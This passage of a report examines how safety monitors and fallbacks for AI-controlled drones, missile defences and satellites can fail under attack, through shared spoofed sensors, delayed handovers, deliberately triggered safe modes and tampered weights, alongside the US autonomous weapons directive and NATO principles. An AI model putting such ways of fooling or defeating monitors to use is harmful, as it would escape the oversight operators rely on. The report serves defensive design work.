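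Loitering gives a drone time to recover or to contact an operator, but a drone with a 30-minute battery that circles for ten minutes uses a third of its flying time. Circling may also make it easier to shoot down. Returning home depends on navigation, which the attack may have corrupted. Inertial sensors alone could guide the drone on a short trip back but not a long one.

### Missile defence may have no safe way to wait

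When the AI cannot be trusted, a satellite can wait for hours and a ground vehicle can stop, but a missile defence system cannot safely pause while a missile is approaching. Holding fire while someone investigates the AI may let the missile through, while firing at everything may hit a friendly aircraft or waste interceptors on decoys.

Suppose q is the probability that an object is a hostile missile, M is the harm if such a missile gets through and F is the harm if the defence shoots down something friendly. If interceptors always hit and are plentiful, firing does less expected harm when

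q × M > (1 − q) × F

If M is ten times F, the defence should fire once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the two harms are equal, it should fire only once q exceeds 50%. Always firing or always holding by default would therefore be wrong in many situations, and an attacker who can shift q can push the defence towards either mistake.

A simpler controller could use a missile's measured path to predict where it will land, and engage anything heading for a defended city. This calculation needs no neural network, but it cannot pick out decoys in space, where a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The defence could also launch early and divert the interceptor if the target turned out to be harmless. This would allow more time to check the target, but it would use up an interceptor even when the check correctly found the target harmless.

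Handing every decision to a person can disable the defence, as the restrictions on Patriot in 2003 effectively did. It may be better to decide in advance which approximate rule applies at each stage of an attack, and to accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong.

### Monitors that share a sensor with the AI

A monitor that uses the same false measurements as the AI may classify an unsafe situation as safe. Suppose an attack makes the docking camera overestimate the distance by half a metre. The monitor switches when the camera reads 1.2 metres, but the chaser is only 0.7 metres away. After the two-second switch, the chaser has 0.5 metres left to brake and hits the satellite at 0.071 metres per second. The neural network in the Jason-1 simulation made distance errors of about half a metre even without an attack.

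InnoCube's monitor reads the same wheel sensors as its AI. On 15 December 2025, one sensor briefly reported a jump of about 185 rpm. Djebko and colleagues could tell the jump was false because the satellite's attitude stayed steady. The affected wheel has a limit of 700 rpm. If it had been turning at 550 rpm, the sensor would have reported about 735 rpm, which could have shut down a healthy controller. A false reading that was too low could hide a real danger.

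The best remedy is to give the monitor a second sensor that the attacker cannot easily reach by the same route. For example, a laser rangefinder could check the docking camera, and the monitor could use the shorter of the two distances. If there is no second sensor and the camera's distance could be wrong by half a metre, designers could add half a metre to the switching distance. The AI would be in control for less time, but this would work without detecting the attack.

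A monitor can check only what its designers can define, even if its measurements are perfect. It can detect when a drone has left its permitted area, but it usually cannot detect when the AI has mistaken a lorry for a tank. Run-time assurance like that tested on the F-16 and in STARS therefore protects well against crashes but does little to stop the AI from attacking the wrong target.

### Handovers that come too late

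In the docking example, an attack delayed the switch. This could happen if the monitor shared a processor with an overloaded tracker. Running the monitor on its own processor would help, and a watchdog timer could start the fallback when the AI gives no answer.

A human operator takes longer than software to take over. If an operator took 30 seconds to understand the problem and take control, the chaser would need 3 metres of room, plus 1 metre for braking, which is quite feasible. A strike drone flying at 15 metres per second, however, would cover 75 metres in five seconds. Jamming may also have cut the link, and the operator may already have more alerts than they can review.

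Designers can have the automatic fallback start before the system calls the operator. A chaser spacecraft, for example, stops and then alerts the operator, so the operator's reaction time no longer affects whether it crashes. This works only when the vehicle can wait, so it is of little use for an interceptor.

### Triggering the fallback on purpose

If a vehicle's safe response is to stop, an attacker can try to make it stop. A false obstacle could halt a ground vehicle in the open, which would count as a successful attack in DARPA's SABER exercises. A satellite that goes idle whenever a reading looks odd is similarly easy to take out of service. InnoCube stays idle until an operator resets it, and its contacts with the ground last at most about 12 minutes.

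Attackers could also target satellites' fault detectors. Shigol and colleagues consider fault detection based on telemetry especially vulnerable to attacks on machine learning. At present such models only advise operators, so a false alarm would waste operators' time but would not put the satellite into safe mode by itself. If operators let the models act alone, an attacker could feed them false telemetry to trigger safe mode, or to prevent it when the satellite needed it.

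Making the monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but also delays real ones. Suppose a docking monitor runs ten checks a second and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm. An hour-long approach has 36,000 checks, so it would average 3.6 false alarms and have only about a 3% chance of none. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate random false alarms and delay the response by 0.2 seconds, or 2 centimetres of travel at 10 centimetres a second. But an attacker who can cause one false alarm can often cause three, so this requirement mainly helps against random errors.

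A graded fallback limits what an attacker gains. In response to a weak warning, the chaser could slow from 0.1 to 0.05 metres per second. If the warning continued, the chaser could stop, then retreat to a parking orbit, and enter safe mode only if its power or attitude were in danger. An attacker who caused only weak warnings over the last 10 metres would delay the docking by 100 seconds instead of ending the mission.

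### Returning control to the AI

Of the two flown systems, Guardrails returned control as soon as the pilot steered away from the limit, sometimes several times in one flight, while InnoCube waits for an operator to return it. Returning control quickly suits a pilot who has made a brief mistake, but an attacked AI may work correctly for a few seconds and then fail again, and repeated switching can itself be dangerous.

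A sensible rule would make it harder for the AI to regain control than to lose it. The docking chaser could retreat to 3 metres, wait a minute and resume only if two independent sensors agreed on the distance. After a third alarm, it could stay in its parking orbit until an operator had checked the data. Each delay would also help an attacker who only wanted to waste time, so a mission with a short window might need a shorter wait.

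Waiting does not help if someone has tampered with the AI's weights or software. Wang recommends treating updates to satellite AI as controlled changes that operators introduce gradually and can undo by returning to an earlier version. After restoring an earlier version, operators should find out how the attacker got in before they let the AI steer again, because the same attack may work on the restored version.

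### What the rules require of weapons

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, effective 25 January 2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

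This text may already be out of date. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest revision. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July Tan (2026) was still arguing for updated definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version.

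The directive's two options amount to aborting or handing control to a person. If an enemy has jammed a drone's link to its operator, the drone can only abort. A missile defence system that aborted its engagement would comply with the directive, but the incoming missile would get through.

Simple monitors can enforce part of the rule by checking a time limit against a clock and a permitted area against a map. But many vehicles get both their time and their position from satellite navigation, so a spoofing attack could mislead both checks. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the original 2012 version of the rule already listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure.

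NATO's 2021 AI strategy is broader and covers all military AI, including software that never fires a weapon. Under its principle of governability, the allies should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is a general commitment and does not specify what a weapon must do during a particular engagement. Suppose a latency attack makes a drone too slow to strike within its allotted time, although its software is otherwise working as designed. The US directive clearly requires the drone to stop or ask an operator, but under NATO's principle someone would first have to decide that being late counts as unintended behaviour.
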